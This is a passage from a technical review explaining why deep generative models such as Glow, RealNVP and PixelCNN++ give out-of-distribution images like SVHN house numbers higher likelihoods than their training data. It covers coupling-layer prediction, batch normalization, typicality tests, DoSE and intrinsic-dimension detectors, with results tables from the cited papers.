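| Gaussian blur | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.312 |
| None (ROSE) | 0.809 | 0.907 | 0.965 |

The singular-value version treats each colour channel as a matrix and keeps only its strongest components. Its score falls from 0.913 at the original brightness to 0.296 on the darkest images. The version with Gaussian blur does better on dark images but fails on bright ones. All three blurred versions look like good detectors at the original brightness, so a benchmark with unaltered SVHN images would not reveal these differences.

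A plausible explanation for the Gaussian blur results is that darkening reduces the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which makes an image more like the blurred images that the background model has learned. The background model then gives the image a higher likelihood, and the ratio falls, as it should for an OOD image. Brightening has the opposite effect. This explanation does not cover the singular-value version, which gets worse with both darkening and brightening.

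ROSE was the most stable method on CelebA faces, but random network distillation varied less on SVHN house numbers. Random network distillation trains a network to respond differently to ordinary and blurred images. With Gaussian blur, its AUROC stayed between 0.907 and 0.991 on SVHN but ranged from 0.053 on the darkest CelebA images to 0.917 on the brightest.

### What the usual benchmarks measure

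Wang and colleagues asked whether high scores on these datasets require any understanding of what the images show. They built a detector from a linear model, which predicts each pixel value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. For images like the training data, the prediction errors should be uncorrelated. For other images, some structure remains in the errors. The detector measures the correlation ρ between errors a fixed distance apart and adds up the squares over many vertical distances:

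Q = D · Σ ρ²

A high Q marks an input as OOD. When trained on CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on SVHN, higher than most of the methods above. It reached 0.99 when trained on CelebA or small ImageNet images. A linear model can't recognise a digit or a dog, so these datasets must differ largely in texture.

The same linear model also reproduced the original failure. Its likelihood, which is that of a single Gaussian with correlated pixels, gave an AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN. Correlations between pixels are therefore enough to produce the inversion, even without a deep network.

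To test whether the scores detect differences in meaning, Wang and colleagues made datasets that differ in content but have similar backgrounds and textures. They used BigGAN, an image generator, to produce OOD images of two kinds of object, such as buses and vending machines, and in-distribution images that were blends halfway between the two. With PixelCNN++, none of the four scores they tried had an AUROC above 0.76 on any of three such pairs. The ratio against a compressor fell to 0.48 on the buses and vending machines, where the OOD images were slightly more complex than the blends. VAEs did better on some pairs, with a highest AUROC of 0.93.

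In a separate comparison, Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio scored 0.79 on SVHN but only 0.45 on CIFAR-100 classes that are unlike those in CIFAR-10. Its success on SVHN therefore depends at least partly on differences in texture.

Blends made by a generator are an artificial test, and Wang and colleagues note that texture can be the relevant difference. X-ray images from different hospitals differ in fine detail, which can mislead a diagnostic model, so a detector that responds to these differences is useful. No method they compared was best on every dataset, and they suggest designing detectors for particular problems, using what is known about the likely outliers.

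## What the layers of a normalizing flow learn

The experiments so far show that likelihood depends heavily on smoothness and texture, but most of them don't examine what happens inside the model. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson examined the individual layers of two flows, RealNVP and Glow. As in earlier experiments, both flows, when trained on CIFAR-10, generally gave higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.060 for RealNVP and 0.055 for Glow.

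### Why a coupling layer has to predict pixels

In a coupling layer, a pattern called a mask decides which pixels the layer copies and which it changes. The changed pixels are the masked ones. In the version that Kirichenko and colleagues write out, the layer shifts each masked pixel and then scales it:

y = (x_masked + t(x_copied)) · exp(s(x_copied))

As before, a neural network computes s and t, and the s values add to the volume term, so training favours large values of s. But a large s also magnifies y, and the latent Gaussian gives low density to values far from zero. The layer can use a large s without a large loss of latent density only if x_masked + t is close to zero, so −t must accurately predict the masked pixel.

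The size of the reward is easy to work out for a single masked pixel whose output goes straight to the latent Gaussian. If r is the prediction error, x_masked + t, the pixel contributes

s − ½ r² exp(2s) + constant

to the log-likelihood, in natural-log units. If the errors on the training images have a typical (root-mean-square) size σ, the best fixed value of s is −log σ, and the average contribution is −log σ − ½ plus the constant. Halving the typical error therefore adds exactly 1 bit per masked pixel.

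In a simple example, each image has two pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The layer copies the first pixel and predicts that the second has the same brightness. In the training images the two typically differ by 0.05, so the layer learns to multiply the prediction error by 20, which adds log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, to the log-likelihood. The table leaves out the constant and the first pixel's contribution.

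| Image | Pixels | Error × 20 | Volume term | Latent penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.40, 0.45 | 1.0 | 4.32 bits | 0.72 bits | 3.60 bits |
| House number | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.2 | 4.32 bits | 0.03 bits | 4.29 bits |
| Random values | 0.20, 0.70 | 10.0 | 4.32 bits | 72.13 bits | −67.81 bits |

The layer scores the house number higher than the photograph, although it was trained only on photographs. Neighbouring pixels are alike in photographs, and even more alike in house numbers.

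Because s is fixed here, the house number's advantage comes entirely from the latent term, as it did in the constant-volume Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues. In an ordinary flow, s can vary with a pixel's surroundings. Kirichenko and colleagues found that s was especially large for background pixels and for large patches of one colour. If the layer multiplied errors by 100 in such patches, the house number's pixel would gain 6.64 bits from the volume term and lose 0.72 bits to the latent penalty, so its advantage would come from the volume term instead. This could explain why SVHN's advantage moves from one term to the other when the architecture changes.

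### Predictions from neighbouring pixels

RealNVP's first layers use a checkerboard mask, so each masked pixel has copied pixels on every side. The next layer swaps the masked and copied pixels. Later layers split the image into several coarser versions and mask half of them, but the network still predicts each pixel from its neighbours.

In a small RealNVP with two coupling layers, trained on FashionMNIST, −t closely matched the masked pixels of clothing and of MNIST digits, which were not in the training data. In a larger RealNVP trained on ImageNet, −t also closely matched the masked pixels of a celebrity's face. Plain areas are the easiest to predict, so this mechanism would also produce the high likelihoods of simple images and black backgrounds.

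One of the paper's reviewers noted a parallel with PNG compression, which predicts each pixel from its neighbours and encodes only the difference. That would help to explain why an image's file size predicts its likelihood under Glow so well.

### Information passed from layer to layer

Good predictions can also come from sources other than neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues built a RealNVP with three coupling layers and horizontal masks, so that each layer copied one half of the image and used it to change the other, masked half. The layers changed the bottom half, then the top half, then the bottom half again. Most masked pixels therefore had no copied neighbours.

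After training on FashionMNIST, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly and changed the image little. The second and third layers predicted their masked halves almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits. Because a network trained on clothing can't work out the top of a digit from its bottom half, Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decodes it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

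For example, let one number, a, stand for the top half of an image and another, b, for the bottom half. In the training data they are unrelated, with standard deviations of 1 for a and 0.1 for b. The first layer adds a to b, giving b₁ = a + b. The second layer uses b₁ as its prediction of a. The error is a − b₁ = −b, typically about 0.1 in size, so the layer can multiply it by 10. The prediction is equally accurate for values of a that never occurred in training, as long as b is small.

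A flow that left *a* unchanged and multiplied *b* by 10 would assign almost the same likelihoods. Accurate prediction in one layer therefore doesn't prove that the whole flow gives an image a high likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues observed co-adaptation with horizontal masks and only hypothesise that it also occurs with the standard masks.

### Where the remaining probability goes

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood does little to encourage a flow to make accurate predictions only for images like its training data, though a flow could in principle learn to do this. The training score would be highest if the density were concentrated entirely on the training images, leaving nothing for the test images. Real flows give training and test images similar likelihoods, so they are far from that optimum and place probability on images outside the training set. Moving this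 probability from one group of unseen images to another doesn't change the training score.

They illustrate this with two densities, each spread evenly over a region of the same volume. One region contains all pictures of faces, including slightly noisy or darkened ones. The other contains all smooth, structured pictures, including faces and house numbers, but no noisy ones. Both densities fit the CelebA training images equally well, but only the second gives house numbers any likelihood. The flow's inductive bias, meaning the tendencies that its architecture and training procedure build in, determines which density it learns.

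The construction described earlier proves the general claim, because it raises the density on chosen OOD images without changing it on the training images. It also gives most test images a density of zero, so a check on held-out data would reveal the problem. But a milder version that puts a small share of the probability on house numbers would pass that check, because it barely lowers the likelihood of the photographs.

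Kirichenko and colleagues also checked whether flows are simply unable to tell datasets apart. They trained RealNVP to maximise

mean log p(x) over target images − mean log p(x) over OOD images with log p(x) > c

where the cutoff c keeps training from lowering the OOD likelihoods for ever. The flow clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever of the two was the target.

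The separation didn't carry over to other datasets. After training to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, the flow gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, instead of a higher one. After training to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, it gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. The outlier losses described earlier used a broad collection of web images, which may be why their benefits extended to SVHN.

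### Different masks and narrower networks

If the inversion comes from neighbouring pixels and co-adaptation, restricting both should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues first compared checkerboard, horizontal and cycle masks in RealNVP models of the same size, with eight coupling layers. The cycle mask divides the image into quadrants and predicts each one from the previous one, so information about a quadrant has to pass through the others before a layer can use it to predict that quadrant again.

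They also narrowed the networks that compute s and t by adding a pair of layers that compressed the internal values to l numbers and expanded them again. This kept the networks from copying their input in detail.

| Version of RealNVP | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | Digits higher | House numbers higher |
| Horizontal mask | Digits higher, less clearly | House numbers higher, less clearly |
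| Cycle mask | Clothing higher | House numbers slightly higher |
| Narrowed networks | Clothing higher | House numbers slightly higher |

For FashionMNIST, l = 100 was enough to give clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, and l = 50 and l = 10 separated them more clearly. At l = 10, the s and t values that the middle layers computed for a digit looked like clothing, so the network had evidently learned something specific to its training data. On CelebA, reducing l to 30 brought the two likelihood distributions closer together but didn't reverse their order. Kirichenko and colleagues present these results as histograms, without AUROCs. Training the flow on features from a pretrained classifier instead of pixels helped much more.

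The restrictions seem to sharply lower the likelihood of some images. In the published version, the log-likelihoods under the ordinary FashionMNIST flow lie roughly between −3,000 and −750, while the plots for the narrowed flows extend to −12,000. Some images, presumably mostly digits, therefore seem to score worse under the narrowed flows than under a model that treats all 256 pixel values as equally probable, which would give about −4,350. A reviewer asked whether the likelihood of the training data had fallen too. The paper reports that the likelihood of clothing stayed the same as l shrank, but this compares the narrowed flows only with one another, not with the ordinary flow.

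Kirichenko and colleagues show images generated by the altered flows but don't measure their quality. They say only that the properties that help a flow generate high-fidelity images can harm detection. The trade-off is clearer in Schirrmeister and colleagues' fully connected Glow, which detected digits much better than the convolutional version but modelled clothing much worse.

### What flows learn besides texture

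Kirichenko and colleagues also displayed the latent values of images as pictures, and the outlines of digits and house numbers were still visible. They concluded that flows encode an image's appearance instead of its content. One reviewer objected that flows trained on faces generate faces, which they could not do if they had learned only local correlations.

An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this objection. Kirichenko and colleagues took a RealNVP trained on CelebA and computed the latent values of images from CelebA, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They replaced the values in a central 10-by-10 square with random ones and ran the flow backwards. The surroundings stayed almost unchanged, and the flow filled the square with a face.

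The reviewer suggested that the content of an image might account for 20 bits and its pixel values for 20,000. A 0.1% variation in the pixel part would then be as large as the content's whole contribution. On this view, the flow does learn content, but its total likelihood is a poor measure of it. The success of likelihood ratios with the same kinds of model also supports this view. The published version acknowledges that flows often generate images with the right content, but does not settle how they do so.

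The reviewer also pointed out that the main evidence comes from the first two or three layers, while later layers perform more complex operations over longer distances. The early layers might contribute most of the volume term, but the paper doesn't measure their share.

### Batch normalization

Many flows contain batch normalization layers, which rescale values to a standard mean and spread. These layers calculate the mean and spread from the current batch of images during training, but normally use fixed averages from the training data during testing. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, compared the two methods on test images. The table gives bits per dimension for RealNVP.

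| Trained on | Images scored | Fixed averages | Current batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |

The change hardly affects familiar images, but it moves house numbers from well above the photographs in likelihood to far below them.

The analysis of coupling layers suggests that this happens because normalizing a batch of house numbers stretches their weak contrasts to the spread usual for photographs. The network then computes s and t as if for a different image, so its predictions are wrong. With the factor of 20 from the two-pixel example, an error of only 0.17 lowers the log-likelihood by more than 8 bits. The latent pictures of Kirichenko and colleagues fit this explanation. When the flow normalized with statistics from the current batch, the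 latent values of a digit clearly preserved its shape, while those of clothing showed no structure.

Song and colleagues used the effect to detect OOD images. They score each test image in two kinds of batch, one with 10% test images and one with 90%, and fill the rest with training images. They classify the image as OOD if the two scores differ by a large amount. With models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.07 to 1.00 for RealNVP and from 0.10 to 0.99 for PixelCNN++. It rose from 0.47 to 1.00 for a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST and tested on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters whose likelihoods overlap with those of the clothing images. WAIC, the ensemble score, reached only 0.16 and 0.09 on SVHN in the same tests.

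The method's weakness is that all the test images in a batch come from the same dataset. A single image of a house number among ordinary photographs would barely change the batch's mean and spread. Song and colleagues report good results when test images make up only 15% of the batch, but those images still come from one dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues note that most applications don't supply images in batches that are entirely in-distribution or entirely out-of-distribution.

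### Models without coupling layers

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, argued that the inversion mainly affects models with convolutional networks and coupling layers, and that newer flows are less prone to it. They tested masked autoregressive flows (MAF), which use fully connected networks to transform each value based on earlier ones, and BNAF, a more flexible related model. For comparison, they fitted a single Gaussian with correlated pixels.

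| Model | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | AUROC, FashionMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 0.865 |
| MAF, 5 steps | 1.0 | 0.918 |
| MAF, 10 steps | 1.0 | 0.735 |
| BNAF | – | 0.5 |

On FashionMNIST, the models that fitted clothing best were the worst detectors, and BNAF's likelihoods for clothing and digits overlapped.

The perfect scores on SVHN are suspicious. The Gaussian's average log-likelihood was 5,060 for CIFAR-10 and −199,300 for SVHN, a gap of about 96 bits per dimension. Glow's gap between photographs and random noise was only 12 bits per dimension. In the experiment of Wang and colleagues, a Gaussian of the same kind showed almost complete inversion, giving the out-of-distribution images higher likelihood. Just and Ghosal may have prepared the two datasets differently. If they listed the pixel values in a different order, for example, the house numbers would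 resemble noise. Newer flows have not solved the problem in general, since Residual Flows and flow matching both show the inversion.

Earlier experiments showed that PixelCNN++ and VAEs, which have no coupling layers, can also give higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data. In tests by Song and colleagues, a VAE trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.13 on MNIST, close to RealNVP's 0.10. Co-adaptation between coupling layers therefore can't be the general cause. Prediction from neighbouring pixels is a better candidate, because PixelCNN++ works this way.

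This account does not explain VAEs as easily. Having few hidden variables restricts them in much the same way as the restriction that helped RealNVP, yet they still give digits higher likelihood than clothing. A reviewer raised this objection, and the meta-review asked Kirichenko and colleagues to make clear that they had studied one type of flow. The published abstract does so.

Flows can also assign misleading likelihoods to data that aren't images. In *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, De Bruin (2024) trained flows made only of basic coupling layers on samples from Gaussian distributions and tested them on nearly 300 other distributions with known densities. The flows gave some outliers disproportionately high likelihoods. The more a test distribution differed from the training data, the more the flow tended to assign it likelihoods like those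 of the training data.

Part of the inversion may not require training. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) found in *InFlow* that a RealNVP initialised with zeros already gave other datasets higher likelihood than CelebA. Untrained Glow also gives somewhat higher likelihood to simple images.

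## Images the model rates highly but never generates: typical sets and intrinsic dimension

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but the images it generates never look like house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues point to a similar case in a model trained on images of clothing. An all-black image had the highest density of all the images they scored, yet the model never generated one.

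How often a model generates a kind of image depends on both the density it assigns to such images and the volume of the region they occupy. A region with high density but tiny volume contains almost no probability. A detector could therefore test whether an input lies in the region that contains most of the model's probability, rather than whether its density is high.

### Where the probability lies in 3,072 dimensions

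A biased coin shows the effect without any geometry. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so their total probability is about 13%.

In information theory, the typical set contains the sequences that a source is likely to produce. Let H be the entropy of a distribution p, which is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. A sequence of N independent samples is typical, for a small tolerance ε, if

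H − ε ≤ −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) ≤ H + ε

A long enough sequence almost certainly meets this condition, by the law of large numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues also apply the definition to single images, arguing that an image's log-likelihood can be a sum over thousands of dimensions, which then serve as the long sequence.

The standard Gaussian that flows use as their latent distribution is a case one can work out exactly. At a distance r from the centre, its log-density in D dimensions is

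log p(x) = −(D/2) log 2π − r²/2

and its entropy is (D/2)(1 + log 2π). A single point is therefore typical if

½ |D − r²| ≤ ε

The left side is zero at r = √D, which is 55.4 for D = 3,072. Almost all samples from the standard Gaussian lie in a thin shell between radii of 53 and 58. The log-density is higher at the centre than on this shell by D/2, or 1,536 nats (natural-log units), which is about 0.72 bits per dimension. But samples practically never fall near the centre, because the volume there is so small. Halving the radius from √D raises the log-density by 1,152 nats, but it shrinks the volume of a shell of fixed thickness by a factor of 2³⁰⁷¹, or about e²¹²⁹. The inner shell therefore contains about e⁹⁷⁷ times less probability than the outer one.

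If such a Gaussian is centred on a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but the samples all look like static.

### A test for typicality

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues turned this definition into a test for a batch of M images, which must all come from the same source. The statistic is the distance between the batch's average negative log-likelihood and the entropy:

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

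Unlike Bishop's rule, the test rejects batches whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. It has four steps:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw 50 random batches of M images, with replacement, from 5,000 genuine images that the model has not seen, and compute ε̂ for each batch.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these values, so that the test should wrongly reject about 1% of genuine batches.
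4. Compute ε̂ for the test batch and flag the batch as OOD if the value exceeds the threshold.

The first three steps need no test images, so one can do them in advance. The results depend heavily on how H is estimated in the first step. H is defined as an average over images that the model generates, but Nalisnick and colleagues got better results by estimating it from training images. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged all batches of 25 NotMNIST letters when H was estimated from training images, and none when it was estimated from generated images. With a Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 78% of pairs of house numbers using training images and 29% using generated images. The version that works therefore compares a batch with the likelihoods of real training images, not with the model's typical set in the strict sense.

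The table shows the percentage of OOD batches that the test flagged, by batch size. The test wrongly flagged 0% to 5% of in-distribution batches.

| Model and training set | Tested on | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
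| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

With ten images per batch, the test works well on the standard cases where out-of-distribution data gets higher likelihood. The NotMNIST results show that the same pair of datasets can be easy to tell apart with one model and impossible with another.

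An ordinary t-test, which checks whether two sets of likelihoods have the same average, did about as well in nearly every case. Under the CIFAR-10 model, for example, it flagged 44% of pairs of house numbers and all batches of ten. The good results therefore show that average likelihoods differ between datasets, but they are not specific evidence that typical sets explain the inversion.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the Gaussian shell directly by flagging batches whose latent points were too close to the centre or too far from it. The test detected only 35% of 25-image batches of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model, and no batches of MNIST digits under the Glow trained on FashionMNIST. Osada and colleagues found that house numbers lie about as far from the centre as photographs do. The test also leaves out the volume term.

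### Why the test needs batches

Averaging the scores of M images divides the standard deviation by √M. If the scores of single CIFAR-10 photographs had a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per dimension (an invented but plausible figure), SVHN's lead of 1.075 bits per dimension would be 1.8 standard deviations for one image, 2.5 for a pair and 5.7 for a batch of ten. The 1% threshold is at about 2.6 standard deviations, so the test should flag roughly half of the SVHN pairs and nearly all batches of ten. The measured rates were 42% for pairs and 100% for batches of ten.

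The log-density of a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, or 0.018 bits per dimension. If CIFAR-10 likelihoods varied that little, SVHN's lead of 1.075 bits per dimension would be 58 standard deviations, and the test would easily detect a single SVHN image. The likelihoods of real photographs vary far more. Since the test misses most pairs of SVHN images, a single thin shell evidently does not describe CIFAR-10 well.

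Very large batches cause a different problem, because random variation shrinks as the batch grows but a constant error in the model does not. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report a typicality test on five tabular datasets using probabilistic circuits, which are models built from sums and products of simple distributions. The target false-alarm rate was 5%.

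| Batch size | Genuine batches flagged | OOD batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 10 | 5% | 35% |
| 100 | 9% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 85% |

The false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% at every size on batches that the circuit had generated. Bhumika K and colleagues conclude that the extra false alarms come from imperfect fit. Their version of the test took its reference values from images or records generated by the model, so it counted any difference between the model and the real data as a sign of foreign input. Setting the threshold with real held-out data, as in the 2019 test, avoids much of this problem.

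Another response to imperfect fit is to use several models. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) proposes accepting only inputs in the typical set of every model in an ensemble, since the overlap should approximate the typical set of the true distribution. The method works to the extent that the models make different errors. Glow models trained on quite different image collections rank images in nearly the same order, so the models in such an ensemble may share most of their errors.

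### Likelihoods that coincide

The test can't detect an OOD set whose average likelihood equals that of the training data, however large the batch is. This is why it fails with PixelCNN on NotMNIST, where the two likelihood distributions match almost perfectly. Nalisnick and colleagues found a worse case with a Glow trained on CelebA. Its likelihoods for faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peaked at nearly the same value, and ε̂ was smaller for the OOD images than for test faces, so any threshold that rejected the OOD images would have rejected the faces too. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

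They call this a fundamental limitation of using such models' likelihoods. The Gaussian example shows that the limitation comes partly from reducing each image to one number. The point whose first coordinate is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 coordinates are zero lies exactly on the shell, so ε̂ is zero, but in practice no sample from a standard Gaussian would have a coordinate that large.

For single images, overlap can even reverse the ranking. If the likelihoods of genuine images vary widely and those of an OOD set cluster near the genuine images' average, the OOD images score as more typical than the genuine ones. Bomatter and colleagues observed this with a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10, where the typicality score had an AUROC of 0.421 on CelebA.

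### Density of states: several statistics at once

One remedy is to check more than one property of each image, as Morningstar, Ham and colleagues do in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The term "density of states" comes from statistical physics, where it describes how many configurations of a system have a given value of some quantity, such as energy. Their method, DoSE, measures several statistics of each image, estimates how common each value is among the training images, and flags a test image if its values are rare.

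For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood, the latent term and the volume term. For a VAE there are five, including reconstruction quality and the KL divergence between the encoder's estimate and the prior. One version of DoSE fits a smooth one-dimensional density to each statistic and adds up the log densities. This treats the statistics as independent, even though Glow's log-likelihood is exactly the sum of its latent and volume terms. The other version fits a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training images in the space of all the statistics.

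Checking the latent and volume terms separately can reveal OOD images that the total likelihood misses. Suppose that for training images the latent term is about 10 and the volume term about 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. An OOD image with a latent term of 14 and a volume term of 16 has an ordinary log-likelihood of 30, so neither Bishop's rule nor the typicality test can flag it, but each term is four standard deviations from its usual value. Morningstar and colleagues found this pattern in a Glow trained on CelebA, for which CIFAR-10 images had ordinary likelihoods but unusual combinations of the two terms.

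The table gives the AUROC of each method on single images, with Glow.

| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, separate densities | DoSE, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
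| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

Typicality corrects the inversion on SVHN. It does slightly worse than likelihood where OOD images already have low likelihoods, because it also penalises in-distribution images with high likelihoods. DoSE improves on typicality in nearly every row, with the largest gain on the CelebA model, where in-distribution and OOD likelihoods overlap. It hardly helps with CIFAR-100, whose images evidently resemble CIFAR-10 images on all three statistics.

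Nobody knows in advance which statistics will help detect a future OOD set, so Morningstar and colleagues tested how well detection works when many of them are useless. They added statistics made of pure noise to those from a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. Adding ten thousand of these lowered the AUROC on MNIST by only about 1%. About 80 misleading statistics, which gave every digit the most ordinary value possible, lowered it by the same amount.

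DoSE also requires a model that has not memorised its training images. DoSE learns the usual values from those images, so if the model fits them better than new images from the same distribution, the new images look unusual. Without extra penalties during training, both Glow and the VAEs memorised heavily.

Not all of these results carry over to newer models. With flow matching trained on CIFAR-10, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.802 for DoSE on SVHN but only 0.432 on CelebA, compared with the 0.976 above. Part of that difference probably comes from how each group prepared the faces. The AUROC of plain likelihood also differed between the two experiments, at 0.914 and 0.496. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels and warn that enlarging the smaller images instead makes them blurry and easy to tell apart. For another detector, the choice of resizing method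 alone changed the AUROC for the same pair of datasets from 0.502 to 0.999.

### Plain photographs flagged as foreign

A two-sided test flags images with unusually high likelihoods, but some CIFAR-10 images have them too. When Bomatter and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images together by typicality, the least typical were simple CIFAR-10 photographs with constant backgrounds. CIFAR-10 contained both the highest and the lowest likelihoods in the combined set. DoSE also ranked CIFAR-10 images as the most anomalous, including some of those with the highest likelihoods, because likelihood is one of its statistics.

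Morningstar and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2020. The genuine images that the typicality test rejected most confidently had either very uniform or very noisy backgrounds.

Any detector with a 1% false-alarm rate rejects some genuine images, but typicality's errors are systematic. It tends to reject a photograph of an aeroplane against a clear sky because the image is plain, even though it belongs to CIFAR-10 as much as any other. Bomatter and colleagues plotted each score against PNG file size for CIFAR-10 test images and found a strong relationship for likelihood, typicality and DoSE. Typicality changes the form of the complexity bias without removing it, because it treats both very simple and very complex images as out-of-distribution.

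Typicality also doesn't explain why the model assigns high density to images of house numbers in particular. It explains how a high-density region can contain little probability, but not how to recognise such a region when its likelihoods are ordinary.

### High density around a thin surface

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, look for such regions by their shape. Images of one kind lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than the 3,072-dimensional space that contains them, because one can change a realistic image in relatively few ways and keep it realistic. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of an image is the number of directions in which the data can vary around it. A point on a circle in a plane has an LID of 1. For images of a single random colour, the LID is 3, one each for red, green and blue.

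If an OOD dataset is simpler than the training data, its images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, and the region around that surface can have a tiny volume. The model can then give the region a very high density but almost no probability.

Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar data form a flat sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The OOD data form a thread far away, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The model puts a small weight δ on the thread and the rest on the sheet. At the centre of each, the density is proportional to

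sheet: (1 − δ) / (σ²ε)

thread: δ / (σε²)

so the thread has the higher density whenever ε is smaller than σδ. For example, let σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10⁻¹². The density at the centre of the thread is 1,000 times as high as at the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in a billion comes from the thread. Someone who looked at a few thousand samples would never see one.

These widths are extreme because the thread has only one dimension fewer than the sheet. Each missing dimension multiplies the density by σ/ε. With 100 missing dimensions, a σ/ε of just 10 would raise the density by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. The model could put a weight of only 10⁻⁵⁰ on the OOD region and still give it a density 10⁵⁰ times as high.

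This account also explains why the inversion goes in only one direction. If a model trained on SVHN house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a high density, it would generate photographs. They lie on a surface with more dimensions than the house numbers do, so the region around that surface would have a large volume and therefore a large probability. Models trained on SVHN don't generate photographs, so on this account they don't give them a high density.

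The argument shows that a model can assign high density to simpler images, but not that it must; the model could equally well give them no weight. To explain why flows assign high density to images of house numbers, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier findings that flows respond to local features shared by all natural images.

### Estimating the dimension and using two thresholds

A flow is invertible, so its samples can vary in all 3,072 directions around any image, but in many directions the variation is negligible. Kamkari and colleagues take the flow's map from latent space to images and compute the singular values of its Jacobian at the given image, which measure how much the map stretches each main direction. They estimate the local intrinsic dimension (LID) by counting the singular values above a cutoff τ.

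They choose τ using only training images. A standard method estimates the dimension from the directions in which each training image differs from its nearest neighbours. They then adjust τ until the flow's average LID on 80 training images matches this estimate. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the calibrated τ gave an AUROC of 0.936, while two fixed values gave 0.730 and 0.737.

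The detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension (LID) are both high. Like Bishop's rule, it flags images with a low likelihood. It also flags images with a high likelihood but a low LID, because the model probably assigns little probability mass to the region around them. Under a flow trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothing images but lower LIDs, as the theory predicts.

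| Flow trained on | Tested on | Likelihood | Both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| FashionMNIST | EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.394 | 0.596 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

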